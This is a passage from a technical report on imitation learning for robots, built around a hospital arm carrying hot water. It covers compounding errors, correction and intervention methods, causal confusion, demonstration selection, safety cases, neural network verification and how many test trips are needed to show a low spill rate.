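where $n$ is the number of recordings, $\lvert \Pi \rvert$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and $R$ is the most reward a single trip can earn. If a delivered cup earns 1 point however long the trip is, the horizon has no effect. If every step earns a point, $R$ grows with $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly, as it does with DAgger. They also proved that correction by the expert can't improve on this result without further assumptions.

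The result requires that the policy use the same weights at every step, as most modern robot policies do, and that the network be able to represent the expert's policy. The second condition fails if the nurse slows down because she hears the patient speak and the robot has no microphone. For experts whose actions vary at random, the loss can still grow quadratically unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues also accept that correction may help in practice for reasons current theory is too coarse to capture.

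### Continuous actions

The calculation with 1,000 policies relies on exact agreement with the expert. A policy can choose the same one of four buttons as the expert, but it will almost never output exactly the same joint speed. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with a simple case, learning a smooth curve from $n$ noise-free points. The average error falls in proportion to $1/n$, but the probability of an exact match stays at zero. In the earlier bounds, $\varepsilon$ would then be 1, which would leave no useful guarantee.

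Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where they might be expected to fade. Here "stable" means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially, both when nobody controls the machine and when the expert does.

Their proof uses pairs of machines that look identical in the recordings. In both, the expert keeps some sideways error at exactly zero, so the recordings never show how she would correct it. Let $a$ be the strength of the learned policy's response to a sideways error. If the policy copies the expert in every other respect, then in one version of the construction each step multiplies the sideways error by

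$$1.2 + a \;\text{ on machine A}, \qquad -0.95 + a \;\text{ on machine B}.$$

The expert uses $a = -1.2$ on machine A and $a = 0.95$ on machine B, and each value cancels any error in one step. But the recordings are not enough to identify the machine, so the learner has to use one value for both. To shrink the error on machine A, $a$ must be below −0.2. On machine B, that multiplies the error by a number below −1.15 at each step, so the error changes sign and grows. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, makes the error 1.075 times as large at every step on either machine, and more than 1,000 times as large after 100 steps. Both machines would have settled without any control, but copying the expert's other movements removes the coupling that kept machine A stable.

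In the general theorem, the error in use over $T$ steps is at least about $1.05^T$ times the error on the situations the expert encountered, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 200 steps, that factor is about 17,000. The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice. If the machine isn't stable on its own, the factor can reach $2^T$, and no kind of policy avoids exponential growth.

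For stable machines, the result has several exceptions. The proof assumes that the policy responds smoothly to the current state alone and that its randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. Policies that break any of these assumptions can avoid the failure constructed in the proof. Diffusion policies and action chunking break them, which fits their better results in the simulations. Behaviour cloning also avoids the problem if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and a learner that knows the machine's dynamics can rule out policies that would destabilise it.

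A policy's error on held-out recordings can be a misleading measure of how well it will perform. In one of the simulations, that error fell as training continued, while the error in rollouts rose. Random commands, which just let the stable machine settle, did better than the learned policies.

The researchers built these worst cases to make imitation fail. Foster and colleagues tested log-loss cloning on a simulated two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, and the shortfall didn't grow when they made the task longer. The theorem therefore means that accurate copying of recorded actions can't by itself rule out exponential drift, not that most robots will drift this way.

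### Chunks and disturbed demonstrations

Developers need to know which of the exceptions they can rely on. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved guarantees for two common techniques.

Action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before it looks again, keeps errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable without the policy's feedback. During a chunk, the policy doesn't respond to its own errors, so the machine's natural stability has time to reduce them. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot must execute them. Predicting a long sequence and using only its first action doesn't prevent this growth. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. On a simulated running robot that wasn't stable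 on its own, chunking failed badly.

Many robot arms meet the condition because a fast low-level controller drives the hand to whatever position the policy commands. The hospital arm in the running example does not meet it because its policy commands joint speeds. If a joint turns slightly too fast for one step, the arm stays out of place until something corrects it. The arm's designers could switch to position commands to benefit from the guarantee.

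The second technique is to disturb the expert's demonstrations. While the nurse steers the arm, the computer adds small random movements to her commands. The cup wanders off course and she brings it back, so the recordings include recoveries. The dataset stores the nurse's commands without the added movements, and includes some undisturbed trips. With this technique, the error is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to $T$, even on machines that aren't stable on their own. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted road images had the same purpose, but a formula supplied the corrections.

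In simulated running tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that one round of disturbed demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, although the learner never controlled the robot during data collection. Larger disturbances generally helped, up to a point. However, storing the disturbed commands in the dataset instead of the expert's intended ones had catastrophic results.

The experts in these tests were pre-trained programs, which, unlike people, don't need time to detect a disturbance. The proof also assumes that the robot's motion changes smoothly with its commands, which is doubtful when the cup touches the table. Zhang and colleagues warn that random disturbances may be undesirable in very dexterous tasks, and few hospitals would accept them when a robot is holding a full cup of hot water next to a patient.

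### Letting the expert take over

DAgger works less well in practice when the expert is a person, because she has to give the right action for every moment of a trip that she isn't controlling. *HG-DAgger*, which presents a variant for human experts, points out that this can make the robot less safe and the labels less accurate, because the robot seems to respond to her commands with a delay. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) adds that people respond late and then overcorrect. Many of the labels are also wasted on situations that a competent robot would never get into.

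Their alternative, Expert Intervention Learning, works more like supervising a learner driver. The robot drives while the expert watches, and she takes control only when she thinks it necessary. She brings the car back to a good position, then hands back control. While she leaves the robot alone, the method treats its actions as good enough. When she takes over, the method treats the situation as bad and uses her driving as an example of how to get out of it. The computer turns these judgements into constraints on a function that scores each action in each state. It then updates the function and starts another round. Starting from scratch, the car learned to avoid collisions with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

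*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) develops the idea by modelling how a person decides whether to intervene. The method can learn a policy from a handful of interventions, and Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it in simulation, on a real robot arm and in a study with human participants.

Both methods assume that the expert approves of the robot's behaviour unless they intervene. If the nurse looks away for ten seconds while the arm passes too close to the patient, the computer stores a hundred steps of bad behaviour as acceptable.

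The robot can also decide when to ask for help. The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* describe a study of such a system, ThriftyDAgger, in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The people intervened 21% less often and the robots got 80% more work done than when the people decided when to step in. But Spencer and colleagues argue that sudden requests for brief control are tiring and can make the robot's motion unstable. The robot also has to recognise that it needs help, which is difficult in situations it hasn't learned about.

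### Adding reinforcement learning

To make a robot better than its teacher, developers let it learn from the results of its own attempts as well as from corrections. A prominent example is RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was used to train the vision-language-action model of the same name.

Developers first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then adapt it to one task with further demonstrations and have it attempt the task on real robots. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert can take over by remote control to correct a mistake.

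A second network, the value function, learns from all these data to estimate how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The computer uses it to calculate the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better things went than expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $V$ is the value function's estimate of the total remaining reward. Suppose each step costs 1 point and an estimated 100 steps remain, so $V(o_t) = -100$. If an estimated 40 steps remain after the next 50, the advantage is $-50 - 40 + 100 = 10$, which means the robot is ten steps ahead of the original estimate. If 70 remain, perhaps because the cup caught on the bed rail, the advantage is $-20$.

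The computer reduces each advantage to a label, "good" or "bad", and the policy trains on the whole dataset with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the software always sets the label to "good". This keeps training close to ordinary supervised learning but also uses bad attempts, which many other methods discard or largely ignore. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on reinforcement learning for such models, classes RECAP as an offline method because it trains on stored attempts. After training, developers can collect new attempts with the improved policy and repeat the process.

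On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours in a home that was new to it. It also assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. These results come from the developer, and halving a failure rate can still leave many failures.

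RECAP also has no guarantee like DAgger's. It reduces distribution shift because the training data include situations that the robot's own policy led to. However, it evaluates those situations with a value function, a learned network that can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. A reward for finishing quickly may also lead a robot to move faster than the nurse would, unless the developers include the risk of spilling or scalding in the reward.

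### The cost of letting the robot make mistakes

DAgger, learning from interventions and reinforcement learning all need the robot to act on an unfinished policy, which behaviour cloning does not. On a ward, the robot would do so near people and equipment. The expert, here a nurse, can cut a mistake short only if she notices it in time. If the arm is moving at 15 centimetres per second and she needs one second to react, the cup travels another 15 centimetres. In the recordings, the cup came as close as 12 centimetres to the patient's hand, so a mistake at that point could carry it into the hand before she reacts.

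When the expert reacts late, the data also includes the robot's mistakes. At ten steps a second, a one-second delay means that the arm was already heading for the patient's hand during the last ten steps before the takeover. Unless the method discards or penalises those steps, the computer will treat them as good behaviour.

The supervisor's job becomes harder as the robot improves. If the arm needs help on one trip in a hundred and each trip takes 20 seconds, the nurse watches for an average of about 33 minutes per intervention. People find it hard to stay alert when so little happens. Spencer and colleagues accept that letting the expert choose when to intervene reduces this burden but does not remove it. Published measurements of how quickly supervisors tire while correcting a learning robot are hard to find, so a hospital would have little evidence for setting the length of a shift.

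The staff could let the arm practise with cold water and a dummy in the bed. Cold water sloshes much as hot water does, so the arm could learn to recover from a tilt or a bump without scalding anyone. But the dummy won't sit up suddenly or reach for the cup, and the first patient who does will put the arm in a situation it never practised.

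## Whether copying a safe expert makes a robot safe

Suppose the nurse has carried hot water to patients for twenty years without scalding anyone. It is tempting to conclude that an arm trained on her recordings will be safe too. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The expert acts safely.
2. The recordings contain the information that her safety depended on.
3. The robot acts as she did, for the reasons that mattered.
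4. The situations the robot meets in use resemble the recorded ones.

If all four are true, the robot should be about as safe as the nurse. But any one can fail while the others hold, and a developer who tries to fix one can make another worse.

### How safely the expert acts

Recordings are weak evidence that an expert is safe. If a nurse spilled water on one trip in fifty, there would still be a 36% chance that recordings of fifty trips showed no spill. Developers also usually train only on successful attempts, so a careless nurse's dataset can contain as few spills as a careful one's.

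Experts also differ in skill. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations by remote control, and six operators of varying skill recorded 50 each. On a task that involved picking up a square nut and placing it on a rod, ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded 79% of the time with the experienced operator's demonstrations and 53% with the mixed set, although the mixed set was larger. The success rate of a network with a memory of earlier observations fell less, from 84% to 78%, but on a harder two-arm task with camera images as input, it fell from 72% to 42%.

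Poor demonstrations can still be useful, however. When the researchers added 100 demonstrations by the two least experienced operators to 100 by the two best, the network with memory improved from 66% to 73% on the nut task, while ordinary cloning dropped from 59% to 47%. Perhaps the network with memory improved because clumsy operators get into more awkward positions and so show more ways to recover.

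All these figures are success rates, and the weaker operators' demonstrations also took longer. Neither success rate nor speed measures safety. A developer who judged skill by speed would underrate a nurse who slows down near a patient's hand.

Developers can try to remove harmful demonstrations, but people are not always good at recognising them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead estimate how the policy's success rate would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more in training. They use an influence function, a standard way to approximate the effect of a training example without retraining the network. The robot first makes some rollouts $\tau$, each with a score $R$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The score for a demonstration $\xi$ is then

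$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $\psi$ estimates how much the recorded pair $(s,a)$ encourages the policy to choose action $a'$ in state $s'$. Suppose a recording encouraged the actions in one successful rollout by 0.1 per step and those in two failed ones by 0.2 and 0.3. Its score is $(0.1 - 0.2 - 0.3)/3$, or about −0.13, so the developer would consider removing it.

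Agia and colleagues tested CUPID, a method for choosing demonstrations, on the mixed-skill demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues had collected. A rival method chose demonstrations that people had rated more highly, but policies trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. How much data a developer could discard without hurting performance depended on the task. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, while removing almost any of them made policies worse at the nut task.

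In a separate test, Agia and colleagues trained a real arm to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations the operator slid the bin into place, and in the rest the operator picked it up and repositioned it first. The policy learned only to slide, which was harmless until the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin. The cameras couldn't detect the change, and the policy failed every time. After CUPID removed or added demonstrations according to their scores, new policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 trials. Methods that judged demonstrations by their quality tended to keep the sliding ones, because these varied less. Large pre-trained models don't seem to solve the problem either. A vision-language-action model trained further on the same demonstrations also benefited from the selection.

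CUPID can identify the habit only after it has made the robot fail, and on a ward such a failure could scald someone. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) avoids the rollouts by estimating how much each demonstration reduces the policy's error on a small set of other demonstrations, chosen to represent the desired behaviour. It filtered out low-quality demonstrations, including failures, and the resulting policies performed better. But the method depends on that small set being chosen well, and error on recordings can be misleading.

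Neither method can remove a habit that every demonstrator shares, such as driving slightly over the speed limit, unless someone counts it as a failure. Even with selection, a robot that learns purely by imitation usually can't outperform its demonstrators.

### What the recordings leave out

A robot that learns by copying an expert may be unsafe even if the expert never makes a mistake. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network to copy a program that drove in a simulator and was designed to obey the traffic rules and avoid every obstacle. They trained the network on ten hours of the program's driving and tested it in the same town. In dense traffic, it reached its destination in only 43% of attempts, and 24% of attempts ended when it hit a pedestrian. The network is now old and its only camera input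 was one small image, so these rates aren't a guide to current cars.

One likely reason is that the expert program had more information than the network. It received the exact position of every car and pedestrian, and it stopped if a pedestrian in its path was less than 5 metres away. The network received an image 200 pixels wide, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", so it had to judge distances from the image.

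Human experts also have information that the recordings lack. The nurse can feel the weight of the water and hear the patient speak. She may take precautions before the recording starts. If she knows that a patient has been confused since the morning, she might bring him a cold drink instead. The dataset then contains no hot-water trip to him, so the robot can't learn from it that hot water was a bad idea. Some of her knowledge may be tacit, which means she uses it but can't put it into words. She might slow down because something about the way a patient is sitting looks wrong to her, but be unable to tell a developer what it was.

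How much an accident matters also depends on context. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, give the example of spilling a liquid, which is a serious danger in an older person's home but may be less of one in a factory. A recording of someone carrying a jar could look much the same in both places. This is one reason they consider safety limits hard to extract from demonstrations.

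Expert demonstrations also rarely include failures, so the data don't show where danger begins. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding failures helps. In its simulation, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner had to reach a series of goals in cluttered rooms. The demonstrator was a policy from earlier research, not a person, and it produced 200,000 steps of data, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

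The collisions can't serve as examples to copy. Wang and colleagues therefore used them only to train the value function, which learns to give low values to situations that tend to end in a crash. The policy copies actions from successful runs only, and each action counts in proportion to

$$e^{\beta A(s,a)},$$

where $A$ is the action's advantage, as in RECAP, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. An action that succeeded but passed through a dangerous spot on the way therefore tends to count less.

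The table shows the averages over three simulated rooms. The offline methods used only stored data.

| Training method | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successes | 13.1% | 82.2% |
| Offline reinforcement learning on successes | 12.3% | 83.3% |
| The same, with failures simply mixed in | 14.8% | 80.8% |
| The same, with failures used only for the value function | 10.9% | 85.3% |

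Using the failures carefully gave the lowest collision rate, and mixing them in gave the highest. But the gain over cloning was modest. The collision rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, and about a third of that drop came from switching to offline reinforcement learning without using any failures. The ranges across runs also overlapped. In the hardest room, the best method still crashed on a quarter of its attempts. On two real robots, the researchers' method avoided obstacles that the others hit, but they show individual paths rather than collision rates.

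Mandlekar and colleagues had already found that failed demonstrations are hard to learn from. For each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one success, with a can placed in the right bin, and one deliberate failure, with the can dropped outside it. Ordinary cloning trained on these recordings succeeded 64% of the time. Two offline reinforcement learning methods, which had access to the outcomes and should have been able to tell good attempts from bad, succeeded 45% and 6% of the time. The best of the six methods reached 75%.

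Collisions in a simulator cause no damage or injury. But for a hospital robot arm, someone would have to stage spills and near misses, and would probably stage only the ones they had thought of.

### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Adding sensors can give a robot missing information, but it can also make a copied policy worse, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed. In its main example, two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives images of the road alone. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks match the recordings well, but on the road the one with the dashboard images brakes only if the light is already on. It has learned to use an effect of braking as the reason to brake, an error called causal confusion.

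In the recordings, the light is an excellent clue, because it stays on for as long as the driver is braking. Once the network is driving, however, the light can't come on until the network brakes, and the network is waiting for the light. De Haan and colleagues describe the difference using two probabilities:

$$p(a \mid o) \quad\text{and}\quad p(a \mid \mathrm{do}(o)).$$

Behaviour cloning learns the probability that the expert takes action $a$ when the observation is $o$. To be robust when circumstances change, a policy needs the probability that the expert would take action $a$ if somebody set the observation to $o$ from outside. These can differ. For example, a driver wouldn't brake because somebody had switched on the brake light by hand. Recordings alone generally aren't enough to determine the second probability.

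To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in five simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings more accurately but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a study of driving in a realistic video game, where a network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's choices better but covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions. Mandlekar and colleagues saw a similar effect with robot arms. When they added joint readings or the speed of the hand to the exact positions of the objects, success rates fell by 49% to 88% of their previous level. They suspected that the network had fitted unnecessary details.

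Codevilla and colleagues found a version of this problem that nobody had introduced deliberately. Their simulator recorded ten steps per second, so a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 steps in which the car is stopped, and in 299 of them the expert keeps it stopped. A policy that follows the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is wrong on only one of those steps, but it never drives off. The trained networks sometimes did this, and more data made it worse. In an unfamiliar town with no traffic, a network trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips, while one trained on 100 hours completed 55%. The share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%.

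A car that fails to move is mostly a nuisance, but on the ward the same shortcut could be dangerous. The arm's current speed is usually the best clue to its next speed, so a policy that relies on it might keep moving the cup steadily towards the table after the patient has put his hand in the way.

A robot that relies on a misleading clue can still do the right thing while the clue and the real cause occur together. But many misleading clues are effects of the expert's own actions, so the clue and the cause can stop occurring together as soon as the robot takes over. The recordings may not determine which clue the policy will use. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. One tended to hit other vehicles, and the other often stopped for no reason.

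Developers have since tried several remedies. Hiding the misleading input works if somebody knows which one it is and the robot can do without it, but a car needs to know its own speed. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also estimate the speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use the camera's view of the road. In an unfamiliar town, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% without traffic but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network with an explicit internal signal for whether the car should stop or go. This reduced the problem considerably, though a few cars still failed to move off at traffic lights.

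De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general method. They trained one network on randomly chosen subsets of its inputs, so that it contained a policy for every possible guess about which inputs matter. With ten inputs, there are 1,024 guesses. To choose among them, the robot either tries some of the policies and keeps the guess that earns the most reward, or asks an expert about the situations in which the policies disagree most. On two simple control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert didn't work on the video games, and the researchers tested the method only in artificial settings.

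Selecting demonstrations can also help. In another of Agia and colleagues' tests, an arm had to pull a book from a shelf, and the correct movement depended on whether another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, the background colour often happened to match the movement, and the policy learned to rely on the colour. It succeeded in 44% of trials before CUPID rebalanced the data and in 84% afterwards. Other researchers add constraints during training. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) bases them on the objects in the image, and *GABRIL* (2025) bases them on where a person was looking.

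However, a better training method can't make up for a cause the sensors don't detect. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the robot's camera can't see the hazard, the light may be its best clue. A hospital would also have to find the misleading clues itself, whereas de Haan and colleagues and Agia and colleagues had planted theirs and knew what to look for.

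Even a policy that has learned the right reasons for the expert's actions makes small errors. These can compound until the robot reaches situations that aren't in the expert recordings, so developers can't assume that use will resemble the recordings.

### What the expert has to do

The expert in this argument has several roles, each with different requirements. As a source of actions, she has to be good at both the task and operating the recording device. A dexterous surgeon may still be clumsy with an unfamiliar controller. Behaviour cloning also works best if she does the task consistently and reacts only to things the robot can observe.

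A robot can infer an expert's goals more easily if she varies what she does, because the recordings can then help distinguish between goals such as moving a cup slowly and keeping it upright. She can also choose demonstrations that make her aim clear. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which robots learned reward functions from people's preferences between pairs of movements. Demonstrations chosen to be instructive made learning more efficient, but the robots still sometimes learned the wrong reward, even from large numbers of comparisons. Causal confusion can therefore affect the goals a robot learns as well as its actions.

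An expert who corrects a robot has to know what to do in situations she would normally avoid. For example, a nurse who never tips a cup has had little practice at catching one as it tips. The expert also has to stay alert and react quickly. Some of her responses can't be tested under realistic conditions. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in danger to find out how she would respond, and what she says she would do may differ from what she would do at the wheel.

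Developers also judge the robot against the expert, most simply by checking how often its actions match hers on held-out recordings. The Pong result shows that this can be misleading. The check also misses the expert's bad habits. If the nurse regularly carries the cup too close to the patient's face, a robot that copies her exactly gets a perfect score. A better test compares outcomes, such as spills and near misses, over many trips by nurses and by the robot in similar conditions. A hospital would therefore need a count of how often nurses spill hot water before it could say that the robot spills less.

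## Why safety is hard to show for a learned policy

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two robot arms. One spills hot water on 1 trip in 100,000 and the other on 1 trip in 500, but nobody knows these rates. The hospital watches each arm make 50 trips. The safer arm will almost certainly finish without a spill, and the other has about a 90% chance of doing so. If both finish cleanly, the hospital has learned almost nothing about which arm is safer.

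Safety assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. A robot can therefore be safe without anyone being able to show it. Assurance needs a stated requirement, evidence from the conditions of use, and a system that does not change after testing. Learning from demonstration makes all three harder to obtain.

### Safety cases and AMLAS

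Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power set out such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the hospital arm, the top claim might be that the risk of scalding is acceptable on a particular ward. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the cup stays away from patients and that the arm stops when someone blocks its way. Each would rest on test results or analysis. Engineers also list their assumptions in the case, such as that staff never fill the cup above a marked line, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

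Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a way to build this argument for a component that uses machine learning. They developed AMLAS at the University of York. It has six stages, which for the hospital arm might look like this:

1. The developer decides which of the robot's safety requirements the learned policy has to meet. If the robot must not scald anyone, the policy might have to keep the cup away from people, while a lid limits how much water can escape.
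2. The developer turns these into requirements that people can measure on the model itself, and checks that they still express the original concern.
3. The developer specifies what the data must contain, collects the data and checks them against the specification. The data might have to include trips at night and patients under blankets.
4. The developer trains the model and tests it during development.
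5. Testers check the finished model against the requirements from stage 2.
6. The developer installs the model in the robot and tests them together.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the second stage with a self-driving car whose object detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person.

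At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a template for that part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. If a problem is found late, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if the arm fails verification with left-handed patients, the developer may need to collect new demonstrations or change the requirement.

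AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the acceptable level of risk as given. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes York's later SACE guidance, which covers the whole robot in its surroundings in eight stages. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations for health care, where medical device rules may also apply.

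AMLAS also focuses on models trained on a fixed set of labelled data, especially classifiers. Behaviour cloning is trained this way too, but a policy's errors can compound, so testers need requirements for complete rollouts as well as for single outputs.

### Writing the missing requirement

Demonstrations replace a written specification, so a tester has little to check the robot against except the expert's behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues find no general agreement on what makes a policy learned by imitation safe. Their comparison of a spill in a home with one in a factory suggests that a single limit won't suit every site.

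One proposed definition, called an execution guarantee, works for any task. A policy has this guarantee within a set of states if, whenever the robot stays in that set, it achieves the highest success rate the policy is capable of. The definition avoids listing hazards, but this limits what it can assure. If "success" means that the cup reaches the table, a trip that carries it over the patient's face counts as a success. A policy whose best success rate is 70% could also satisfy the definition.

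Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, shows how easily a task objective can omit safety. If a robot is rewarded only for putting a cup of water in the right place, it loses no reward for spilling water on nearby electronics. A careful person might move the electronics first, but it is hard to write an objective that leads a robot to do the same. A demonstration can show this precaution, but it can't establish when it is necessary.

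A developer can set safety requirements without specifying the whole task. A nurse's recorded demonstrations can teach a robot arm how to carry a cup, while the developer separately lists the ways the arm could hurt someone and sets a limit for each. For example, the developer might require the cup to stay at least 20 centimetres from the patient's hands. But the nurse's cup came within 12 centimetres on some trips, which would break this rule. The hospital then has to decide whether the limit is too strict or the nurse's habit, which the robot would otherwise have copied, is unsafe.

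Someone also has to decide how often the robot may break a limit. Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting this rate by comparing the robot with an existing system, using established standards, or consulting people who know the setting. They add that the requirement should reflect any help the robot gets from other equipment or people. If a nurse supervises the arm, the policy may not need to be as reliable by itself, but people tend to trust automation too much, so the nurse may fail to step in.

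For judgements that are hard to reduce to a number, Bharadhwaj suggests that human auditors watch short segments of the robot's behaviour and mark each one as acceptable or not. The robot would then come with a sheet that gives the share of acceptable segments for each task. A nurse acting as an auditor could object to a movement that merely looks threatening, but the audit can't cover hazards that never come up while the auditors are watching. A score of 99.9% could also hide a rare disaster, because a segment in which the arm scalded someone counts the same as one in which it moved awkwardly.

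### Why proof doesn't yet reach camera-based robots

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence about every operating scenario the developer has defined, from tests or from analysis of the model. Analysis is attractive because it can cover infinitely many situations. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given set, or to find an input that violates the condition.

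A tiny network shows how this works. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, which engineers write as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

and suppose that $y$ must never exceed 1.5. A simple verifier finds the range of each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so it concludes that $y$ is at most 2 and can't prove the requirement. This bound is too loose, because the two units are never positive together. The verifier can split the problem into $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$. In each half, one of the units is always zero, so $y$ is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

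However, splitting can produce too many cases to check. If 300 units can each be on or off, there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers avoid checking most of them by finding tighter bounds, but hard problems can still take far too long.

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. However, the teams choose that track's benchmarks by vote, and most of the problems are far easier than verifying a robot policy. The paper still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

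The competition included transformers, the type of network behind many vision-language-action models. The two image transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, compared with about 80 million in Zhao and colleagues' policy. The designers had cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. The networks classified 32-by-32-pixel images and were right only about 60% of the time. The verifiers had to prove that the answer stayed the same when every colour value changed by at most 1/255 of its range.

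The size of the network is only part of the difficulty, because the changes being checked can also be very small. One image classifier in the competition had 138 million weights, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. A benchmark for indoor robots used camera movements, which are more relevant to a robot arm, but its examples were a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. At 15 centimetres per second, the camera on the hospital arm's wrist would move 0.01 millimetres in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

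Nobody knows how to describe the inputs that matter on a ward as a simple set of pixel values. "Every image in which the patient's hand is near the cup" includes different hands, sleeves, blankets and lighting. One remedy is to connect the controller to a second network that generates images from a few numbers. In a benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, this reduces the input to four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce an image of a blanket over a hand, the proof doesn't apply to that case.

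Even a proof for every possible image would cover only one decision. To prove that a whole trip is safe, the verifier would also need a model of how the arm, the water and the patient respond to each action. Researchers can do this for some small systems. The competition included control tasks with two to six state variables, where the verifier had to check a safety condition over the full range of states. A patient's movements, such as suddenly sitting up, are hard to model with so few variables.

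Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers classed as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

The best approach is to verify something smaller than the whole policy. For example, a developer could add a simple component that limits the robot's speed near people, and prove that the limit holds whatever the policy outputs. The proof would still depend on the sensors detecting the people.

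### The rule of three

When developers can't prove that a policy is safe, they have to test it. Suppose each trip has the same unknown probability $p$ of a spill, and the trips are independent. The probability of $n$ trips without a spill is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

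For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

To show that the arm spills on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 trips without a spill. At two minutes per trip, including refilling the cup and resetting the scene, that is 1,000 hours of testing. If the arm spills once, the hospital would need about 47,000 trips in total.

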